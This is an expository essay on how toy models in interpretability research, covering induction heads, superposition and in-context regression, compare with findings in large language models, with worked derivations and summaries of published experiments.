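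A less obvious choice was how to represent position. Anthropic's models supply positional information to the queries and keys without adding it to the residual stream. GPT-2 does add it, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence there of a second way to build an induction head. In this version, an earlier head attends from the final A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B. The output is the same, but the information passes through the query instead of the key. Anthropic's toy models could not have developed this version, so studying only those models would have missed it.

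Removing depth hid other mechanisms that might explain learning from context. The two-layer models had 24 heads, and the only other candidates were simple copying heads, which one-layer models also have. Anthropic's largest model in the follow-up study had 40 layers with 40 heads each. Olsson and colleagues recognised that other combinations of heads could form in such a model. They considered this the most compelling alternative to their own explanation, and the concern turned out to be well founded.

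### From repeated text to in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model improves at a task by using the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Elhage and colleagues argued in December 2021 that induction heads explain it in small attention-only models. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models, from one-layer transformers to one with 13 billion parameters, and ablated heads more than 50,000 times.

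Their measure was the token-loss difference, or how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, it rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. (A gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The models became better at predicting repeated phrases and worse when a phrase broke the pattern. For example, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice in the opening of *Harry Potter*, and after this change the models were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

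Olsson and colleagues got causal evidence in the small models, which had one to six layers, by removing one head at a time. They found that almost all of the token-loss difference in attention-only models came from induction heads. They considered the evidence strong that induction heads were the main mechanism in small attention-only models, but weaker for small models with MLPs.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models. The computation needed for a complete set grows faster than the model, so a thousand times the parameters requires about ten thousand times the computation. Its argument about large models therefore rests on timing, a few examples and analogy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching words when text switched between English, French and German. Another matched lines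 such as "January bird" and "April fish", both a month followed by an animal, and gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions. These examples showed that induction heads can match by meaning as well as by exact token, but did not establish how much in-context learning depends on these heads.

Timing was weak evidence as well. Olsson and colleagues had one training run per model, and all the models saw the same data in the same order, except in the experiments that changed the dataset. Anything else that formed during the same period of training would have produced the same correlation. They said that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational and could be confounded. Quanta Magazine (2022) soon brought a simpler version to a wider public, reporting that the results "carry over" to full-scale transformers, though it said only that induction heads appear to contribute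 strongly to some of these models' abilities.

The results also suggested a problem with the measure. After the abrupt change, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had almost the same token-loss difference, though such different models are unlikely to be equally good at learning a new task from examples. The larger model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. Olsson and colleagues knew that others used "in-context learning" to mean success after a few worked examples, but they chose their measure because it did not depend on a particular set of tasks.

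### Function vector heads

Few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a few worked examples, became the more common measure. It also drew attention to another kind of head. Suppose a prompt gives several English words with their German translations and ends with a new English word. Certain heads produce an output that represents the task, "translate into German", more than any particular word. Adding this output, called a function vector, to the model's activations on another prompt makes the model translate even when that prompt has no useful examples. Todd and colleagues (2024) and Hendel and colleagues (2023) discovered function vectors independently.

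Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They scored induction by feeding each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measuring how strongly each head attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

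Yin and Steinhardt measured each head's function vector score with a causal test. They averaged the head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that an English word might be paired with the wrong German one, and inserted the average output into the model as it processed the shuffled prompt. The score was the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

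They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Ablating the strongest induction heads could therefore also remove heads that carried function vectors.

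Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function vector heads by replacing the outputs of between 1% and 20% of the heads with their averages. They then tested few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to compute the function vector scores. They first ran the ablations without accounting for the overlap between the two sets of heads. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, as earlier studies had found, but ablating function vector heads reduced it even more.

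Next they spared the top function vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. Ablating the remaining induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy, and in models above 1 billion parameters the effect was about the same as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the two grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model both kinds of head mattered about equally, so an experiment at that size would not have revealed the difference found in larger models.

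The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with at least 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this difference more than ablating function vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' claim is therefore better supported on the measure they used than on few-shot accuracy, to which readers often applied it. But in the smallest models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, neither ablation affected the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small attention-only models.

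The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The experiment also spares the heads that score highly on both measures, so it tests only the induction heads that do little else. It shows that few-shot accuracy does not depend much on those heads, but induction may still matter in the heads that do both.

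Induction heads may also develop into function vector heads during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to improve. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and then strengthened gradually. Many of them began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction.

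They suggest that a model first learns induction, the simpler mechanism, and that some induction heads then develop into more useful function vector heads. This would explain why few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear and continues to improve long afterwards, but not why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may be doing both jobs, with their attention becoming more varied as they take on the second. But ablating function vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage, which this account does not easily explain. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and check whether function vector heads still form.

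### Changing the data and the depth

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that strengthens them might improve it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text and compared them with models also trained on short copying exercises. In the main version, each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The exercises were frequent at first and faded out over training. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation.

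At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers. Few-shot results did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with exercises averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained on ordinary text. At that size, the model trained on ordinary text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list, and it also had higher early peaks in induction scores.

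Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, the score on the simple tasks fell by 19.5% in the model trained on ordinary text and by 14.5% in the one trained on forward copying. Removing random heads lowered it by only 4.0% and 2.6%. At 0.13 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score by 22.6% and 4.9%. The exercises had apparently produced more heads that looked like induction heads without making the model depend on them more. Several heads may have learned the same function and been able to replace each other. The models given exercises were also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so the loss of natural training data may have contributed.

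Sabry and Belz chose heads to ablate by induction score alone, so some may also have carried function vectors. This overlap could explain why the drops after ablation seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar drop before they controlled for the overlap.

Architecture can change how much a mechanism matters even in models that all contain it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. The first had 36 separate layers from the start. The second began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying the middle four, and the copies then trained independently. The third had 28 layers but ran eight of them twice, so text also passed through 36 layers in total. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

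In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them came from two of those four. Kapl and colleagues then repeated the ablations, excluding overlapping heads. Removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In all three models, though, function vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads still mattered more for the token-loss difference. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's main distinction in new architectures, but Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the differences vary between seeds.

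The two measures diverged even more clearly during training. As training continued, few-shot performance improved in all three models while the token-loss difference fell, because the models got better at predicting early tokens faster than they got better at predicting later ones. A researcher using only the token-loss difference would have concluded that the models were getting worse at in-context learning.

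### What carried over to larger models

Elhage and colleagues reported that large models form many induction heads, built mainly on previous-token heads as in the two-layer network. Tom Lieberum found heads with the same behaviour in public models, including GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). There is less evidence that these heads work by the same circuit, since Olsson and colleagues could not fully reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, and GPT-2 appears to have the second version as well. Induction heads formed at a similar point in training across model sizes, but they formed in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the first half of the layers in the 24-layer and 40-layer models.

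The claimed role of induction heads in few-shot learning did not carry over to larger models. Two attention layers were a good choice for discovering how a network copies a repeated pattern, but they were unsuitable for measuring how much of a larger model's ability depends on that copying. To measure that, the researcher has to restore what the toy model left out and repeat the ablations at each size, using the same measure of behaviour and separating overlapping heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, the difference became visible only above 70 million parameters.

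## Choosing the statistics of the data: superposition

The induction-head experiments mostly used real text, so the main choice was the network. In research on superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, researchers often invent the data as well. Even if the network stays the same, which features occur together in the data can determine whether two of them end up pointing in opposite directions or in the same direction.

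### The ReLU reconstruction model

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which features have overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a trained network would use superposition. Nobody had a list of a language model's true features, so they invented their own features.

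Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Their network compresses it to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)² over all features, where I_i is the importance of feature i. For a single feature, the reconstruction is

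x′_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i).

The first term comes from feature i itself. The sum is interference, the amount the other active features add or subtract because their directions overlap with W_i.

Elhage and colleagues made three main assumptions about the data: features are sparse (rarely active), they outnumber the dimensions, and they differ in importance. In the basic experiments, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. They call the uniform distribution arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural. The assumption that features are independent has more serious consequences than the choice of distribution.

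Without the ReLU, the network stores only the m most important features, in perpendicular directions. With the ReLU, the number it stores depends on sparsity. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data still stores only the two most important. When each feature is inactive 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

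Sparsity matters because the ReLU can remove some interference. If one feature is active, a feature pointing the opposite way receives a negative number, which the ReLU correctly sets to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. The remaining errors come mainly from overlapping features that are active at the same time, which seldom happens when features are rare and independent.

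In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at 1/2 and at a few other fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which asks how electrons on a sphere should spread out to minimise their repulsion.

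*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) has since classified these shapes mathematically. This explains the toy model better, but doesn't make the shapes more likely to occur in a language model. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their set-up. They expected superposition to generalise, but were much less sure about the polygons. Redwood Research replicated the basic results and found that the boundary between storing and dropping a feature looked quite different with other activation functions.

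### A ReLU in the wrong place

In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, Neel Nanda describes a failed first attempt at this model, in which he put the ReLU on the compressed layer instead of the output. The results looked interesting, but training had given the compressed layer a large positive bias, so its ReLUs received only positive numbers and passed them on unchanged. This made the layer effectively linear, and a large negative bias at the output cancelled the shift.

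A ReLU in the middle would not help this network, because the features already exist in the input and the compressed layer only has to carry them. A ReLU there would discard information, whereas one at the output can remove interference. The compressed layer corresponds to the residual stream in a transformer.

Elhage and colleagues had the same problem when they added a ReLU to the compressed layer and kept the one at the output. If the compressed layer had biases, training made them positive. Without biases, a network with enough features imitated one by averaging over many of them. They considered this a significant drawback of the variant and changed the task to one that would need the hidden ReLU. The new target was the absolute value of each feature, which two neurons can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Networks trained on this task had some neurons that responded to one feature and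 others that responded to several, as real networks do.

A researcher can catch this kind of mistake by checking how often each ReLU outputs zero on the training data. A ReLU that almost never does is effectively linear on that data. Nanda has seen several toy-model projects produce interesting networks that missed a key part of the original problem, and he thinks finding the right model is harder than analysing it.

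### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version of the reconstruction model can be solved in a few lines of algebra, and it shows how much depends on the features being independent. Two equally important features share one dimension. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniform on [0,1].

One solution gives the features opposite directions, W = (1, −1), with zero bias. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, the network recovers both values exactly. If both are active, the larger value is reduced by the smaller one and the smaller becomes zero, so each output is wrong by min(x₁, x₂). The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, so the two squared errors sum to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

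The other solution keeps the first feature and gives up on the second, always predicting its mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4. Setting the two losses equal gives

p²/3 = p/3 − p²/4, so p = 4/7.

When p is below 4/7, using opposite directions gives a lower loss than keeping one feature, and a much lower loss when features are rare. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 when using opposite directions and 0.031 when keeping one feature.

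A trained network can also adjust the lengths of its vectors and its biases, so it need not switch solutions at exactly 4/7. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and saw a sharp boundary between the solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived an exact solution for the two-feature model without biases. He found that the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one solution to the other, and that features that are both common and important can end up with similar directions.

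Now suppose the two features always occur together with equal values. If they share a direction, with both weights equal to 1/√2, each output is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which equals each input. Opposite directions now fail, because the two features cancel in the compressed layer and both outputs are zero.

| Arrangement | Loss if independent | Loss if always together and equal |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, zero bias | p²/3 | 2p/3 |
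| Keep one feature, predict the other's mean | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Shared direction, zero bias | p/3 − p²/4 | 0 |

Correlation reverses the ranking of the solutions, although the network, the loss and the frequency of each feature are the same. If the features are independent, overlap in the same direction only causes errors, but if they are correlated, the overlap helps to reconstruct both because each feature is evidence for the other.

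Elhage and colleagues did test a weaker kind of correlation, in which features became active together but their values stayed independent. In the two-feature example, a shared direction would then have a loss of p/12 and opposite directions a loss of p/3, so sharing would still be better. When their networks had enough room, they gave correlated features perpendicular directions. With less room they placed the features side by side, and with even less they merged each pair into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. The original paper therefore gave evidence that correlation changes the geometry, but it did not include the broad pattern of correlations found in text, where thousands of words are related to different degrees.

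### Restoring the correlations of real text

Researchers looking inside language models had meanwhile found two patterns that the basic toy model did not explain. Features for the months of the year lay in order around a circle, as did features for the days of the week. Features with related meanings also formed clusters. If overlap only causes error, a network should spread features apart, and there is no reason for "December" to be close to "January".

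Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra hardly ever come up together, so a model can use the same dimensions for both with little interference. The days of the week may share dimensions because their order is useful information. The basic toy model contains only the first kind of sharing.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reconstruction network but replaces its invented features with words. The vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after very common words such as prepositions are removed. Each input is a "bag of words" covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for every vocabulary word that appears there and a 0 for every other word. The training data has about 1.6 million such inputs.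 The features are still known exactly, as in the original toy model, but their frequencies and correlations now come from real text.

The trained networks reproduced both patterns. Words formed clusters for categories such as sports, verbs and proper names, and the twelve months formed a circle. The circle was already present in the data. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, arranges the months in a circle without any neural network.

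Prieto and colleagues call the helpful kind of overlap constructive interference. In their clearest example, the network reconstructs "Christmas" as about 0.2 instead of 1 when it is the only word in the input. In 81% of the test inputs that contain "Christmas", the other words bring the reconstruction closer to 1, with "December" among the main contributors. "Beatles" depends on context even more, since the network reconstructs it reasonably well in normal text but almost not at all on its own.

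These networks still need the ReLU. When a passage mentions December and other seasonal words but not Christmas, a negative bias followed by the ReLU keeps the output for "Christmas" at or near zero. Many words rely on both mechanisms. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a purely linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to a chosen standard, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

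### Compression and weight decay

Whether a network uses constructive interference depends on how tightly it has to compress the data. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the clusters were distinct, and with 800 they were much weaker. Prieto and colleagues found the same dependence in a simpler test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. With up to five dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

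Different groups of words make this change at different sizes of the compressed layer. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the layer, the months became perpendicular while the Roman numerals were still in an ordered arrangement. A single network can therefore contain several kinds of geometry, and looking at only one group of words would mislead us about the rest.

Weight decay made the clusters reappear in the 800-dimensional network. In the two-feature example, the opposite directions each have length 1, so their squared lengths add up to 2. The shared directions each have length 1/√2, so the total is 1. More generally, a network that filters out interference needs a vector of about length one for each stored feature, so the total squared length grows with the number of features. A network that projects the data onto its m main directions of variation needs a total of m. Weight decay penalises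 this total, so it favours the projection when the correlations are strong enough for the projection to work.

This gives a researcher two settings to match as well as the data. A toy model trained on real word statistics could still fail to form the clusters if its compressed layer were too wide or it had no weight decay. Language models usually compress heavily and are trained with weight decay, so the comparison with them is more plausible.

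A network can arrange features in a meaningful geometry without storing each one well. In the 200-dimensional network, words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed subgroups within a science cluster, even though the network could reconstruct many of these words only partly. It had in effect learned that a word belonged with astronomy before it had the capacity to distinguish that word from its neighbours.

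Orderly shapes can also arise without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to output the compass direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so there were no correlations to copy, yet the network's internal vectors contained a map. Linear readouts recovered the coordinates of cities that were not used to fit them. The network had learned the coordinates because the task required them, and the circles of numbers in networks trained on modular addition have a similar origin. Before attributing a shape in a language model to superposition, a researcher should therefore check whether the shape matches how often the features occur together.

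One control is to shuffle each word's column of zeros and ones separately across the training inputs. This preserves how often each word occurs and destroys its correlations with other words. If the circle of months disappears after retraining, the correlations caused it.

Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on a second collection of web text and in a small transformer, which they trained to list every word seen so far rather than predict the next word. For full-scale models, their evidence was that their shapes resembled those others had reported. Their results show that word correlations and compression can produce such shapes, but not how much these causes contribute in a language model. They also have no complete theory of when a network will use constructive interference and when it will filter interference out.

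### Feature dictionaries from Claude 3 Sonnet

Nanda points out that GPT-2 small can tell apart about 50,000 possible input tokens with only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, which is a reason to expect some superposition in language models. The argument is limited because each position in the text starts with just one token, and Elhage and colleagues note that a network can tolerate extreme overlap between items that never occur at the same time. The harder question is whether a model stores many features that can be active together.

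Researchers try to separate the features again with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a language model's activations. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Its loss penalises both errors in rebuilding the activation and the use of many directions at once.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and each dictionary accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

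Many of the features had recognisable meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Others responded to the same concept in several languages, or to errors in code. Templeton and colleagues turned features up or down and found that the model's output changed in ways that fitted their interpretations. This causal evidence is more informative than the labels, because a feature could match a concept without the model using that feature.

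The size of the dictionaries is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. About 65% of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, though the remaining 12 million or so still far outnumber the dimensions of any known residual stream. But the researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and the penalty in the loss made its features sparse. The method assumes that features are directions and that they outnumber the dimensions, so it would have returned a long list of sparse features even if the model organised its information differently. The evidence it provides for superposition therefore comes mainly from the features that turned out to be interpretable and to affect the output.

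The dictionaries also don't fully explain the model. Up to 35% of the variation remained unexplained, and Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features capture the model's computations. Ivanov and colleagues add that a list of separate directions leaves out how the features are arranged. For example, a dictionary might have twelve entries for the months without recording that they form a circle. Prieto and colleagues suggest testing sparse autoencoders on their bag-of-words networks, where the features and their geometry are known.

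Once the features are found, we still need to work out how they connect. When feature directions overlap, the weights between two layers can link unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to toy models to study these accidental links, which they consider a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model.

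### Superposition and scaling laws

Another way to test the toy model is to derive a number from it and measure that number in language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, did this for the relation between a model's width (the number of dimensions in its residual stream) and its loss. They used almost the same reconstruction network as Elhage and colleagues, with 10,240 independent features of unequal frequency and widths from 8 to 1,024.

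In their first scenario, which they call weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features and drops the rest. Its loss then depends on how often the missing features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network stores the first m, the loss is proportional to

1/m^(α−1).

The benefit of extra width therefore depends on the data, and if the frequencies don't follow a power law, neither does the loss.

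In strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from their overlaps. There is a geometric limit on how small these can be. Among ν vectors of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))),

which is close to √(1/m) when ν is much larger than m. The error is the square of the overlap, so the loss should be proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width should halve it. Liu and colleagues tried three very different frequency distributions and fitted the loss to 1/m raised to a power. The exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05. The rule breaks down when a few features are much more common than the rest (α above about 1.5), and the loss then falls faster.

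They compared this prediction with four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 0.1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Part of a language model's loss will remain however wide it becomes, because text is never fully predictable. They therefore fitted

L = C/m^a + a constant,

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset, but with the same C and a for all of them. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. This is one joint estimate, so it doesn't show how well each family would fit by itself. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

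Both values are close to 1, though each is about two margins of error below it. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss instead of 50%. This is a good quantitative match for such a simple model, which the researchers did not fit to language data. Token frequencies in the test datasets also had an exponent near 1, which is within the range where the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.

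It is less certain whether superposition is the cause. For the comparison, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined only the matrix that converts the residual stream into scores for the next token, leaving out the transformer layers, where a model does most of its processing. The wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the two sources of loss should be roughly balanced in well-proportioned models, but they did not measure the contribution of depth.

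They also found that the average squared overlap between the rows of this output matrix is roughly proportional to 1/m. That agrees with the theory, but random vectors have the same property, so it is weak evidence of what training has done. An exponent near 1 is also not unique to superposition. Liu and colleagues cite another toy model that predicts a loss inversely proportional to width because a wider network averages out more noise, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires, which would exclude language models.

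Liu and colleagues' results on weight decay seem to contradict those of Prieto and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used strong weight decay to suppress superposition, and reversed it, pushing every vector towards length one, to encourage superposition. In Prieto and colleagues' bag-of-words networks, weight decay made overlapping clusters more common. The difference in the data can explain this. Liu and colleagues' features are independent, so a feature with a very short vector is practically lost. When features are correlated, one with a short vector can still be recovered using the features near it.

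The two groups also measure superposition differently. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2. In an ideal projection of 10,000 words onto 200 dimensions, the squared lengths would average 200/10,000, or 0.02, which corresponds to a length of about 0.14, so most of the words would not count as represented. Studying how weight decay affects superposition in a language model would therefore require a measure that allows for correlated features.

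Liu and colleagues varied how often their features occurred and how many were active at once, and the exponent hardly changed. They did not vary the correlations between features, which changed the geometry in the bag-of-words networks, so their experiments can't establish whether correlations would change the exponent. Developers have mostly made models above about 70 billion parameters deeper instead of wider. Liu and colleagues therefore predict from their theory that the loss of these models will depend increasingly on the layers that the toy model omits.

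## Choosing the task: in-context learning

Correlations in the training data can change how a network stores its features, and the task determines what the network has to compute with them. Tasks that share a name can require different computations. For example, researchers often study in-context learning in small networks using either linear regression or classification. In linear regression, the network estimates a numerical rule from the examples in its prompt. In classification, it can find the example that resembles the query and repeat that example's label. A language model completing a list of translations might do either of these, or something else.

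### Estimating a rule from numbers

When GPT-3 translates a word after a few examples, it may be learning the task from them or only recognising a task from its training text. To study learning without recognition, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers on numbers instead of text in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). For each prompt, a program drew a random list of 20 weights, w, and a series of random inputs, x₁, x₂, …, each also a list of 20 numbers. It then computed each answer as yᵢ = w · xᵢ. The transformer, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, received the inputs and answers in turn and learned to predict the answer to the latest input. Since w changed with every prompt, the network had to infer it from the examples.

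*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this procedure as learning a learning algorithm. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and the network turns each new set of examples into predictions. The algorithm it learns depends on the prompts the researcher generates.

Garg and colleagues' transformer did nearly as well as least squares, the standard method, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. This shows that a transformer can do regression from its prompt, but not how it does so.

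### A gradient step in one attention layer

One proposal is that the transformer carries out gradient descent while it reads the prompt. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly makes whichever small change to the weights would reduce the error fastest. Under this proposal, the transformer's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent updates the weights of a small linear rule implicit in its activations.

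von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out one such step. With n examples, the error of a rule w is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0, the gradient is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. A step against it, with learning rate η, gives

w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for a query x_q is

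(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q).

Linear attention is attention without the softmax, so the raw scores are the weights. Suppose each example occupies one token that contains both xᵢ and yᵢ. If the keys and the query read the x part, the score of example i is xᵢ · x_q. If the values read the y part, the head sums yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q) over the examples. The output weights then multiply this sum by η/n, which gives exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

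If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line y = 2x, and the query is 3, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying the scores by the answers 2 and 4 and adding the results gives 6 + 24 = 30. Dividing by the number of examples gives 15, so the layer predicts 15η. With η = 0.4 the prediction is 6, which is also the least-squares answer, and with η = 0.2 it is 3.

The value 0.4 happens to suit these inputs. If the second example is (3, 6), which lies on the same line, the same calculation with η = 0.4 gives 12 instead of 6. Training can find the η that works best on average, but one step with a fixed η is not equivalent to least squares.

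Researchers also can't identify the algorithm from a single prompt. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of w, which pulls the estimate towards zero. With λ = 1, it gives 5 on the original prompt, and so does a gradient step with η = 1/3. After the change to (3, 6), ridge regression gives about 5.5 and the gradient step gives 10. Researchers therefore have to compare algorithms on prompts where their outputs differ.

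### What training finds

Handwritten weights show what a transformer could compute, but not whether training produces such weights or whether a language model trained on text has them.

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples. Its predictions matched one gradient step closely, including on inputs of a different scale from those in training. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets had the same loss. This is direct evidence about the mechanism. But the layer had few alternatives, since *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best that a single layer of linear self-attention can do.

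Linear-attention networks with several layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps, but for a five-layer network they had to tune two settings per layer. Averaging that network's weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker there. Networks with ordinary softmax attention also matched gradient descent less closely.

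The construction assumes that each input and its answer share a token, but in a text prompt they are separate. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Its first layer apparently combined neighbouring tokens, much as a previous-token head does, which left only the second layer for the step. This worked only when the first layer used softmax.

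Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues studied the same question at about the same time, using standard transformers with softmax and MLPs, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). They proved that such networks can implement gradient descent or ridge regression. They also compared trained networks with several algorithms on prompts with fewer examples than input dimensions, where many rules fit the examples perfectly and the algorithms give different predictions. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

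The noise in the data mattered as well as the depth. When Akyürek and colleagues added random errors to the answers, their large transformer behaved like ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights, which is the best possible predictor in this setting. A network can thus change algorithm within one synthetic task, and a researcher who had trained only one-layer networks would have given a misleading account of the deeper ones.

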